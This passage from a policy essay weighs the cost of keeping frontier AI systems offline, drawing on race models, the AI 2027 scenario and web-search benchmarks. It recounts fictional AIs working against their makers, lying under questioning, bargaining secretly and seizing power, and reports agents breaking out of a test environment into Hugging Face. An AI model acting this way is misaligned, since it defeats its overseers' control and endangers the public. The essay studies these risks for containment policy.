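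The Omegas also face no competitor, so they can wait months while engineers learn a new technique. The story is a good counterexample to the claim that domination always requires a connected system, but it is poor evidence about a developer whose rival is six months behind. Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark insisted Prometheus would eventually escape its isolation.

### *AI 2027* and a rival two months behind

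*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading project with a close rival. The scenario was meant as a prediction and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main foreign competitor is the Chinese company DeepCent. OpenBrain usually keeps its newest model for its own research and sells an older or smaller one.

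| Date in the story | Newest model inside OpenBrain | Newest model on sale | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | Agent-1 | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1-mini | Steals Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Two months behind |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini | Three months behind |
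| December 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 | Agent-3-mini | Level |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors have matched its previous model, and Agent-3-mini after other American companies have nearly caught up with its automated programmer. Neither release changes the gap with China. China narrows that gap through theft, and OpenBrain widens it again with its larger supply of chips. OpenBrain moves quickly because it uses its best model for AI research. By August 2027, its algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as people could improve them without AI. Two months at that rate equal about four years of ordinary progress, which helps explain why such a short lead alarms Beijing.

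After the theft, OpenBrain isolates itself only partially, by closing most of its data centres' outside connections. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that the centres must still exchange enormous files during training, and that throttling those links would slow progress too much. But they expect OpenBrain to lose relatively little by closing many of its fast internet connections. A thief would then need more than three months to copy Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes.

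A link that slow carries at most 1.3 megabytes a second, which is enough for about 18 billion words of plain text a day, some 2,000 times what the hundred readers in the earlier example could read. A developer could therefore slow the link to make its weights much harder to steal without restricting the flow of written results. But this would do little to stop a system from sending out instructions or computer code.

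China goes further and moves much of its computing power into a guarded zone at a nuclear power station, with the external connections closed. The United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage there. DeepCent, the air-gapped project, advances at half OpenBrain's pace in August, but AI 2027 attributes the difference mainly to DeepCent's shortage of chips. The White House also orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further that month, and the company's research continues to accelerate.

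AI 2027 seems to treat live internet access as useful for training. In some training exercises, Agent-3 gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem to solve with a thousand other copies of itself. The scenario doesn't estimate how much worse Agent-3 would be if it had practised on an offline copy of the web.

In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the story branches on their decision.

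In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows from two months to three while Agent-5 works only inside the company. OpenBrain then connects Agent-5 to the outside world to turn that lead into factories, weapons and political influence. Agent-5 begins to advise cabinet members and military leaders. By mid-2028 it is available to the public, and the army is taking people out of its decisions. Agent-5 also manages new industrial zones, where it instructs workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the American and Chinese zones are producing a million robots a month.

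Connecting Agent-5 also gives it the power it was seeking for Agent-4. In 2029 it and the Chinese AI design a common successor, which kills almost everyone the following year. An air gap around Agent-4 would not have prevented this by itself, since Agent-4 never tries to leave. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that it had more to gain by staying, winning trust and shaping its successor, though they acknowledged that they could be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left their test environment, so a developer can't count on a system staying inside its environment.

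In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, questions the copies in isolation and catches them telling contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain has lost its lead by December. This slowdown comes from switching to a more transparent model, so it offers little evidence of how much disconnecting a model would slow a project.

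The President recovers the lead by shutting down rival American projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times China's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's model 150-fold. When the President then asks Safer-3 for advice, it warns that China will gain an overwhelming advantage if America keeps its AI "bottled up" while China lets its systems improve themselves and enter its army and economy.

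This passage comes close to the claim that a leader must eventually connect its system, but it combines two kinds of restraint, not improving the AI and not connecting it. A country that stopped improving its AI would fall behind even if every copy had perfect internet access. It would lose less if it kept improving its AI in a closed building and let engineers work from the AI's designs, though the authors don't estimate how much less.

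The President chooses to race. AI systems direct factories on both sides of the Pacific, and in May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its superintelligent Safer-4. Neither country crushes the other. Their AI systems secretly negotiate a division of future resources, and the stronger American side gets most of the resources in space. Safer-4 negotiates for its owners, whereas Agent-5 in the race ending bargained for Agent-4, so connecting an AI system gives its owners power only if the system is loyal to them.

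AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), an assessment by the scenario's own authors, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, with most other predictions on schedule. At that rate, according to the assessment, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. The assessment cannot test the scenario's predictions about isolation, because OpenBrain does not make those decisions until 2027. But if rounds of research take longer, relying on human couriers would be less of a handicap.

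*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario that Rodriguez and Cox describe, recommends removing much of the race. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". An isolated project could tolerate long delays under such a deal if each side could check what the other was doing.

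### Turning a lead into power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted both an air gap and a decisive lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the American government would and should take charge of the most advanced AI work. He called for models to be trained and run in data centres with no outside connection and with physical security like a military base's. This would protect the weights from China and be a first barrier against a system that tried to escape. He hoped for a lead of a year or two, which would leave time to slow down for safety. His timetable was short. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* records that he considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", when forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

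Aschenbrenner expected the lead to become power through research and industry. Huge numbers of AI researchers would compress decades of military development into a few years. In factories, AI systems would first replace human managers and direct human workers, and then robots would take over. An air-gapped system could do the research and hand over finished weapon designs, but it would have more trouble directing a factory in another state.

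The project could give the factory's managers complete plans, as the Omegas did, and accept some delay, or it could put a less capable model on the factory's network. More radically, it could build the factory inside the fence and link it to the AI system by a closed network. Lorries could bring in steel and take away drones without any data crossing to the internet. But the system would then control machines that could do a great deal of damage, so the fence would protect outsiders much less than if the system only wrote reports.

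The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, examined a similar plan in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In its "US National Project" scenario, which draws on Aschenbrenner and on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. The agenda lists keeping a lead in AI and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties. One of its some 400 research questions is how the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

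A government could solve every problem of secrecy and research speed and still not know what its system should do next, which is a large gap in a plan for winning. The institute rates the project's risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access to the technology, but rates the risks of war, loss of control and a lasting bad regime as high. Isolation helps mainly with secrecy and limited access. It might delay a loss of control, but a rival that cannot tell what is happening inside a sealed base may become more willing to attack it.

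In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers whether a country could gain dominance through economic growth, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the smaller one stays the same number of years behind and keeps the same share of output. But if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. The leader would then pull further ahead, even if its rival later followed exactly the same path.

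A simple equation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose output *Y* grows at the rate d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*<sup>2</sup>, so that doubling the economy also doubles its percentage growth rate. The solution is *Y* = 1 / (*a*(*T* − *t*)), where *T* is the date when the formula gives infinite output. When the leader is ten years from *T*, its output is 1.1 times that of a rival one year behind on the same path. When the leader is one year from *T*, its output is twice the rival's, and five weeks from *T* it is about 11 times as large. Real output cannot become infinite, because land, energy and raw materials run short, but the leader might dominate well before they do.

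With such growth, a small delay can lose the race. Suppose the leader is ten years from *T* and a connected rival is 11 years away. If isolation reduces the leader's *a* by a tenth, the leader needs 11.1 years and the rival wins. This happens only if isolation slows the growth of the physical economy. If factories would take just as long to build with a connected AI, isolating the research system changes nothing in the equation.

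*AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of US car factories, which together make about a million cars a month, might yield 100,000 robots a month. It assumes that superintelligent systems could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, partly by staying on the phone with every supplier and watching every worker through a camera. An isolated AI couldn't do that, though it could prepare unusually clear instructions. The Omegas' engineers worked from reports and needed up to two years to build better computers. The two stories assume different technologies, so comparing them can't give a figure for the value of connection, but it does indicate that the delay would probably come from coordinating people and materials.

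In each of these accounts, the same author or team decides what every side will do. In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, different players act as the rival governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity was critical and that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust. These are the observations of people who ran the games, and the games had invented rules. Even so, they make it hard to believe that the Omegas could expand for years without a serious response, because a slow route to power gives rivals more chances to act.

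### Who has to be online

The owner has to be in contact with the outside world in every scenario, but its best AI system needs that contact only for some kinds of work.

| Work | Example | What has to be online |
|---|---|---|
| Selling films and inventions | Prometheus | The owner and its companies |
| Doing simple tasks for strangers | Prometheus | Narrow programs that the system has written |
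| Improving AI | OpenBrain until late 2027 | Mainly the owner, though OpenBrain also uses live access in training |
| Designing weapons | Aschenbrenner's proposal | The owner and its manufacturers |
| Reporting events as they happen | Prometheus's news channels | At least an inward flow of data to the system |
| Running distant factories from moment to moment | Both endings of *AI 2027* | A capable system, though perhaps not the best one |
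| Disrupting a rival's computers and supplies | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Capable agents able to act outside |

The narrow programs are the most promising compromise, because the system that writes them can stay offline. The Omegas' transcription program was safe because it received one file, returned one text and remembered nothing. A program that managed a thousand suppliers would need to remember past dealings, send messages and respond to surprises. The more of this work the owner gave it, the more it would resemble the system the owner was trying to keep offline.

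## Race models and the price of a slower method

A race model derives each competitor's responses from what that competitor wants, whereas the writer of a scenario decides how rivals respond and how far behind they are. A reader can also change one number in the model and see what else changes. Few race models mention internet access, but they describe competitors who must trade safety against speed, as a developer does when it isolates a system.

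### Two teams and a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

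A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, that loss equals half the difference in ability between the strongest possible team and the weakest. If isolation were the only precaution, reducing the speed a team lost through it would have the same effect as raising μ. An offline copy of the web that halved this loss would double μ.

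Armstrong and colleagues solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *εse*/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the change only makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

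If each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a team with capability 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, while a team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25. The weaker team seldom wins, so it loses little by making a win more dangerous.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between them. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It has no reason to do so if the leader keeps *s* at or below Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader 0.8 ahead can therefore choose a safety of 0.8 without being overtaken, but a leader 0.3 ahead can choose only 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

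Averaging the paper's solutions over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and more hostility usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, five teams run a 4.0 per cent risk and two teams 4.7 per cent, because with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they know something. Whether it is safer for teams to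 know each other's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ, as the two rows with an enmity of 0.5 illustrate.

The public case is the most relevant to isolation, since AI companies have a fair idea of how their rivals' released models perform. A developer can accept a slower method if it has a clear lead, but not if it has a close and hated rival. This agrees with the argument about human couriers. A weakness of the race model here is that it assumes a developer can get complete safety by accepting a fixed disadvantage, whereas isolation gives only partial protection.

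### When luck matters

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the model. If two states have scores *k* and *k*′, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k* − *k*′))). Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small difference in performance affects who wins.

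The same loss of speed reduces a state's chance of winning more when the race is more decisive. Suppose two states have equal scores and isolation lowers one state's score by 0.1 points. Its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to about 47.5 per cent at *m* = 1, to 35 per cent at *m* = 6, and to zero in a perfectly decisive race.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know where they stand. States compete less when they discover they are far apart. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions drastically, but only when a small lead is likely to be enough to win. In the worked example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below.

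Decisiveness may rise as a technology gets nearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. If AI follows the same course, competitors will see isolation as most damaging to their chances of winning when their systems are most dangerous.

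The model can also count the loser's precautions, because a project may cause a disaster before anyone has won. This version fits internet access better than the original, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The race is also more dangerous in this version. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own or the other's capability, each side may choose as little as half the safety it would have chosen in the original version. Its own precautions slow it down just as much but give it only half of the protection.

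### How long a four-month lead lasts

These models use abstract scores, but a developer deciding whether to isolate a system would measure its lead in months. If isolation slows the leader by a fraction *d*, then by the formula from the first section a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*d* months. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. That gap is not any one company's lead over its nearest competitor, but it can serve as an illustrative value for *L*. With *L* = 4 and *d* = 0.2, the rival catches up after 20 months, and six months of isolation shortens the lead by 1.2 months.

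The leader needs to stay ahead only until it reaches its goal. If the goal is *T* months of connected work away, a leader that loses a fraction *d* of its speed to isolation needs *T*/(1 − *d*) months, and a connected rival *L* months behind needs *T* + *L*. The leader finishes first as long as *d* is smaller than *L*/(*T* + *L*). For a goal 16 months away, a leader four months ahead can give up a fifth of its speed. With a lead of 12 months it can give up 43 per cent, and with a lead of one month only 6 per cent.

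Compounding progress changes how much of a capability advantage each month of lead provides, but it does not change when the rival catches up, provided that isolation reduces speed by the same proportion at every level of capability. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's system twice as capable as its rival's, and losing 1.2 months reduces that to 1.6 times. If capability doubles every month, the same loss reduces the leader's advantage from 16 times to 7 times. However, *d* would probably rise as rounds of work got shorter. If published research speeds everyone up, a lead in months shrinks even without isolation, as in Kokotajlo's example of the 300 secret ideas.

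The formula leaves out several things a developer would want to know. Setting up isolation takes time, as OpenAI found. If setup delays the work by one month, the four-month lead lasts 15 months instead of 20. A connected rival, however, may lose time to accidents and the investigations that follow. If it loses 5 per cent of its time this way, the gap closes at 0.15 months per month and the lead lasts 27 months. If it lost more than a fifth, the isolated developer's lead would grow. Theft of the weights could end the lead immediately, whatever the value of *d*.

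Letting a rival catch up may also be dangerous in itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, concludes that if competitors are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from deploying it unless it catches up. A leader that uses up its whole lead on isolation might give its rival a reason to stop being careful.

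### What a month of delay has to buy

Whether a company will accept such a delay depends on how much danger the delay removes and who benefits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this for three competing companies in the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize against any one rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all three.

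By these odds, a company four months ahead of a single rival would win 57 per cent of the time. Six months of isolation at *d* = 0.2 would lower that to 55 per cent. This loss is small, but the company weighs it against a benefit that is also small, because it counts only its own share of the harm it prevents.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*). Three racing companies will each accept one more month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule bound all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 reflects impatience, meaning the lower value of a prize that comes later. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

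Suppose isolation delayed all three companies by a month and reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 74 per cent. The hazard would fall by 0.039, about 16 times the reduction the companies would require under a common rule. Yet none of them would isolate its system voluntarily, because a racing company would require a reduction more than twice as large.

The figures describe a scenario and don't estimate how real companies behave. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. How high the hurdle is depends largely on that assumed speed. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company that delays by a month loses its place in the race, and most of the added safety goes to others.

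### Openness and the room for safety

The size of the lead depends partly on what developers publish. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and scientific ideas. He expected mostly benefits in the short run, since more people could use existing techniques. But he thought that around the arrival of advanced AI, openness could tighten the competition, making it more likely that a developer could not win while using "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance".

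Isolation can both slow a developer and protect its lead. If openness reduced a lead from 12 months to one, a developer with 16 months of work to go could give up only 6 per cent of its speed, instead of 43 per cent, before its rival caught up. Keeping the system off the live web during research might slow the developer by no more than 6 per cent, but having a committee approve every document that leaves the building would probably slow it by more.

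Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques and a project's goals plausibly good, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans. A project could follow this advice while keeping its system offline, because its staff can still publish their containment methods. Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publications build their reputations, and that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from publishing.

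Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, at least in its ideal form. If every company immediately published every finding about capability, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. Each company would also be fully exposed to the shared hazard that its research increased. In his model, the companies then slow down to the pace that a common rule would set.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom feared that openness would make the race closer, while Gan's result requires openness so complete that no developer can get ahead. Gan admits that actual releases fall short of this, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too. A company that publishes its findings a month late has a one-month lead, which leaves very little time for isolation but is still worth competing for.

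### Rivals who attack instead of running faster

In the models so far, competitors can only speed up or slow down, but a losing state could also attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this to prevent any country from winning outright. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A superintelligence would threaten other states whether its makers controlled it or not, so those states would disable the project before it was finished. Rival states might start by spying on the project, and could then blackmail an insider into corrupting the training data, hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

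Isolation would close some of these routes by making it harder for hackers to interfere with training from abroad. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that to spy on most AI companies, an attacker needs only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, and the staff of an isolated system would still have phones. Insiders could still do damage, and a missile could still hit the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary building project and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

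A rival might find an isolated project less threatening than a connected one. While the system stays offline, it cannot break into the rival's power grid or direct drones, and an accident is less likely to spread across a border. But the rival can't see whether the system is offline, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether one of its cables leads to the internet. Even a rival that knew the system was offline would not be much reassured, because the owner might connect it in an afternoon, and by then the system might already have designed the weapon the rival feared.

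Isolation also hides how far a project has got, and such secrecy has sometimes fuelled a race and sometimes avoided one. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues link the rapid American build-up to this belief. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while they had 40. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. An AI project that uses as much electricity as a city is more likely to provoke a build-up like the American one, because rivals would know that it existed but would have to guess how advanced it was.

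Hendrycks and colleagues also compare hardened data centres to missile defences. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit those defences because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a hardened data centre could cause the same fear, and that even a rumour of one might. They had bunkers in mind, but strict network isolation also removes a rival's mildest ways of interfering. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that a country that prefers mutual vulnerability to a race should not pursue the highest grade of cybersecurity. Rivals should be able to see into its projects and use a cyberattack if they feel they must stop one, because otherwise they may turn to missiles.

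This result is a problem for anyone who wants to isolate AI for safety, because the barrier that contains the system also blocks foreign intelligence services. Inspections might let rivals check on a project while its system stays isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. Inspectors could check the cables during the same visit, though they would have to return often.

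### Doubts about sabotage

Critics doubt that states would act at all. In the blog post *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that deterrence requires common knowledge. Every major power would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that some other power believed it too, and that this other power would really try to stop a project. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. The threshold for superintelligence is much vaguer than the threshold for a bomb, which makes it easier for governments to do nothing. Thezvi also questions what an attack would achieve, since developers keep backups and a few months of delay may not matter much.

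If the lead is only four months, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Delaney counts sabotage attacks as successful if they cause a delay of at least six months. Six months is five times the delay caused by six months of isolation at *d* = 0.2. The effect of isolation on the likelihood and success of sabotage may therefore matter more to a leader than the direct loss of speed.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack and cause such a delay at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war also at 60 per cent. Together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he also gives reasons China might not attack. It might fear escalation,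 expect to catch up by copying, or never find a clear moment to act because the American project grew in small steps.

If the critics are right, a leader can isolate its system without provoking an attack, and sabotage would not stop it from gaining a decisive lead. But Thezvi's doubts do not make such a lead any safer to pursue. The post also describes the rewards for secrecy as immense, which would make any agreement based on mutual visibility hard to keep.

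### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence would endanger the state that does so, even under the two assumptions that make a race seem necessary. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed.

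If the prize is that large, rivals have reason to go to war to stop a state from winning it. The state could avoid war only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, did not know about its progress, or thought they might win themselves. If they did not understand what was coming, there would be no reason to race. Hiding progress would be difficult, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If rivals thought they might win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

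Success would bring further dangers. An advantage over every army and every other AI system probably requires extremely fast progress, because rivals would keep up with slow progress. But the faster the progress, the less time developers have to learn how to control the system. And if they keep control, the few people in charge would have power over their own country as well as its enemies, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a threat to democracy.

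They argue that an air gap may be expensive and put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one guarded place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Rivals would also keep pace if their spies could still get in, and might resort to force if they couldn't. An air gap makes force more likely without ruling out spying, since people can still be bribed or blackmailed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine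 chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

Their conclusion thus depends heavily on how bad a race would be. In their own counterexample, a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, would rationally go ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma from the start. It assumes that states care about their capability relative to rivals and that defeat is a more immediate danger than AI. On this view, every state reduces its precautions to the lowest level it can tolerate.

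*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that can produce both situations, depending on how likely an unsafe player is to lose everything. Two players who always play safe get 59 each. A player who is always unsafe gets 121.6 against a safe player and 68 against another unsafe one, but may lose everything. If the chance of that is between about 13 and 51 per cent, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being unsafe though both would be better off safe. Between about 52 and 92 per cent, they are in a trust dilemma, and above that safety is the only sensible choice. The 13 per cent threshold follows from the payoffs, and the paper calculates the others.

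Whether competitors will agree to isolation therefore depends partly on which risks it reduces. If it mostly protects strangers, such as the owner of a hacked website, a developer bears little of the risk and will be tempted to reconnect its system. If it mostly keeps developers from losing control of their own systems, each has a selfish reason to isolate and needs only some assurance that the others are doing the same.

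### If every competitor isolates

If the leader and its rival both isolate their systems and both lose a fifth of their speed, the lead stops shrinking. A rival that was four months behind would now need five months to reach the leader's present capability. Sixteen months of work would still take the leader 20, so isolation would delay both developers and reduce their income, but it would no longer change who is ahead.

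The burden might be unequal in practice, because a company whose main product is a web-browsing agent has more use for live access in training than one that sells a programming assistant. A third competitor that stayed connected would gain on both, and each party to the agreement could work a quarter faster by secretly reconnecting. Gan summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and a hidden connection would pose a similar problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for secrecy by assuming that a company's internal capabilities become visible, and bring profit and risk, only after a delay. That assumption is too optimistic for internet access, because a system can harm outsiders long before its release.

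A leader could make the agreement more attractive by offering something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An AI company might share its offline copy of the web or the designs of its sealed training environments. This would make isolation easier for its rivals without telling them how to build a better model, and Bostrom thought this sort of openness was plausibly good.

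On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. His summary of the terms does not mention any duty to keep systems off the internet. A company could isolate its systems as one of its controls, but it would have no promise that its competitors would do the same.

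In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would race harder in response. A common rule on speed would bring it down to 6 per cent. When a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

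The cutoffs at OpenAI and Anthropic in October came closer to a shared restriction on internet access than the accord did, but neither company's decision binds anyone else. A rule that bound other companies would have to define which of their activities it covered, and it would need inspectors who could tell an offline copy of the web from the real one.

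## Experiments on what live internet access adds

The race formulas need a value for *d*, the fraction of its speed that a developer loses by isolating its system. Experiments on web search measure how much better a model answers questions when it can look things up, and how much of that benefit remains when it can search only stored or simulated pages. They do not measure *d* directly.

### One model, with and without the web

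OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as science, history, politics and entertainment. A typical question lists several clues and asks who or what fits them all. The clues could be five facts about a minor novelist, each from a different website. The answers are short, so they are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions, and OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve them with or without browsing. An early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches, could not solve them either.

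This selection makes the web look more useful than it would be in ordinary work, because OpenAI left out questions that its models could already answer from memory. But newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave recent models four attempts at each question and counted the question as correct if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp right without any tools and 73.0 per cent with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4 per cent without tools and 69.8 per cent with them. Each generation of models seems to learn more of the old web in training, which leaves less for a search to add, though some of the benchmark's answers may also have got into the training data.

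The gains are smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored 50.2 per cent without tools and 58.2 per cent with them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, cite a rise from 25.4 to 38.6 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 with web access. They also tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, with and without web search on several sets of medical questions.

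| Questions | Model | Without tools or search | With them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 |
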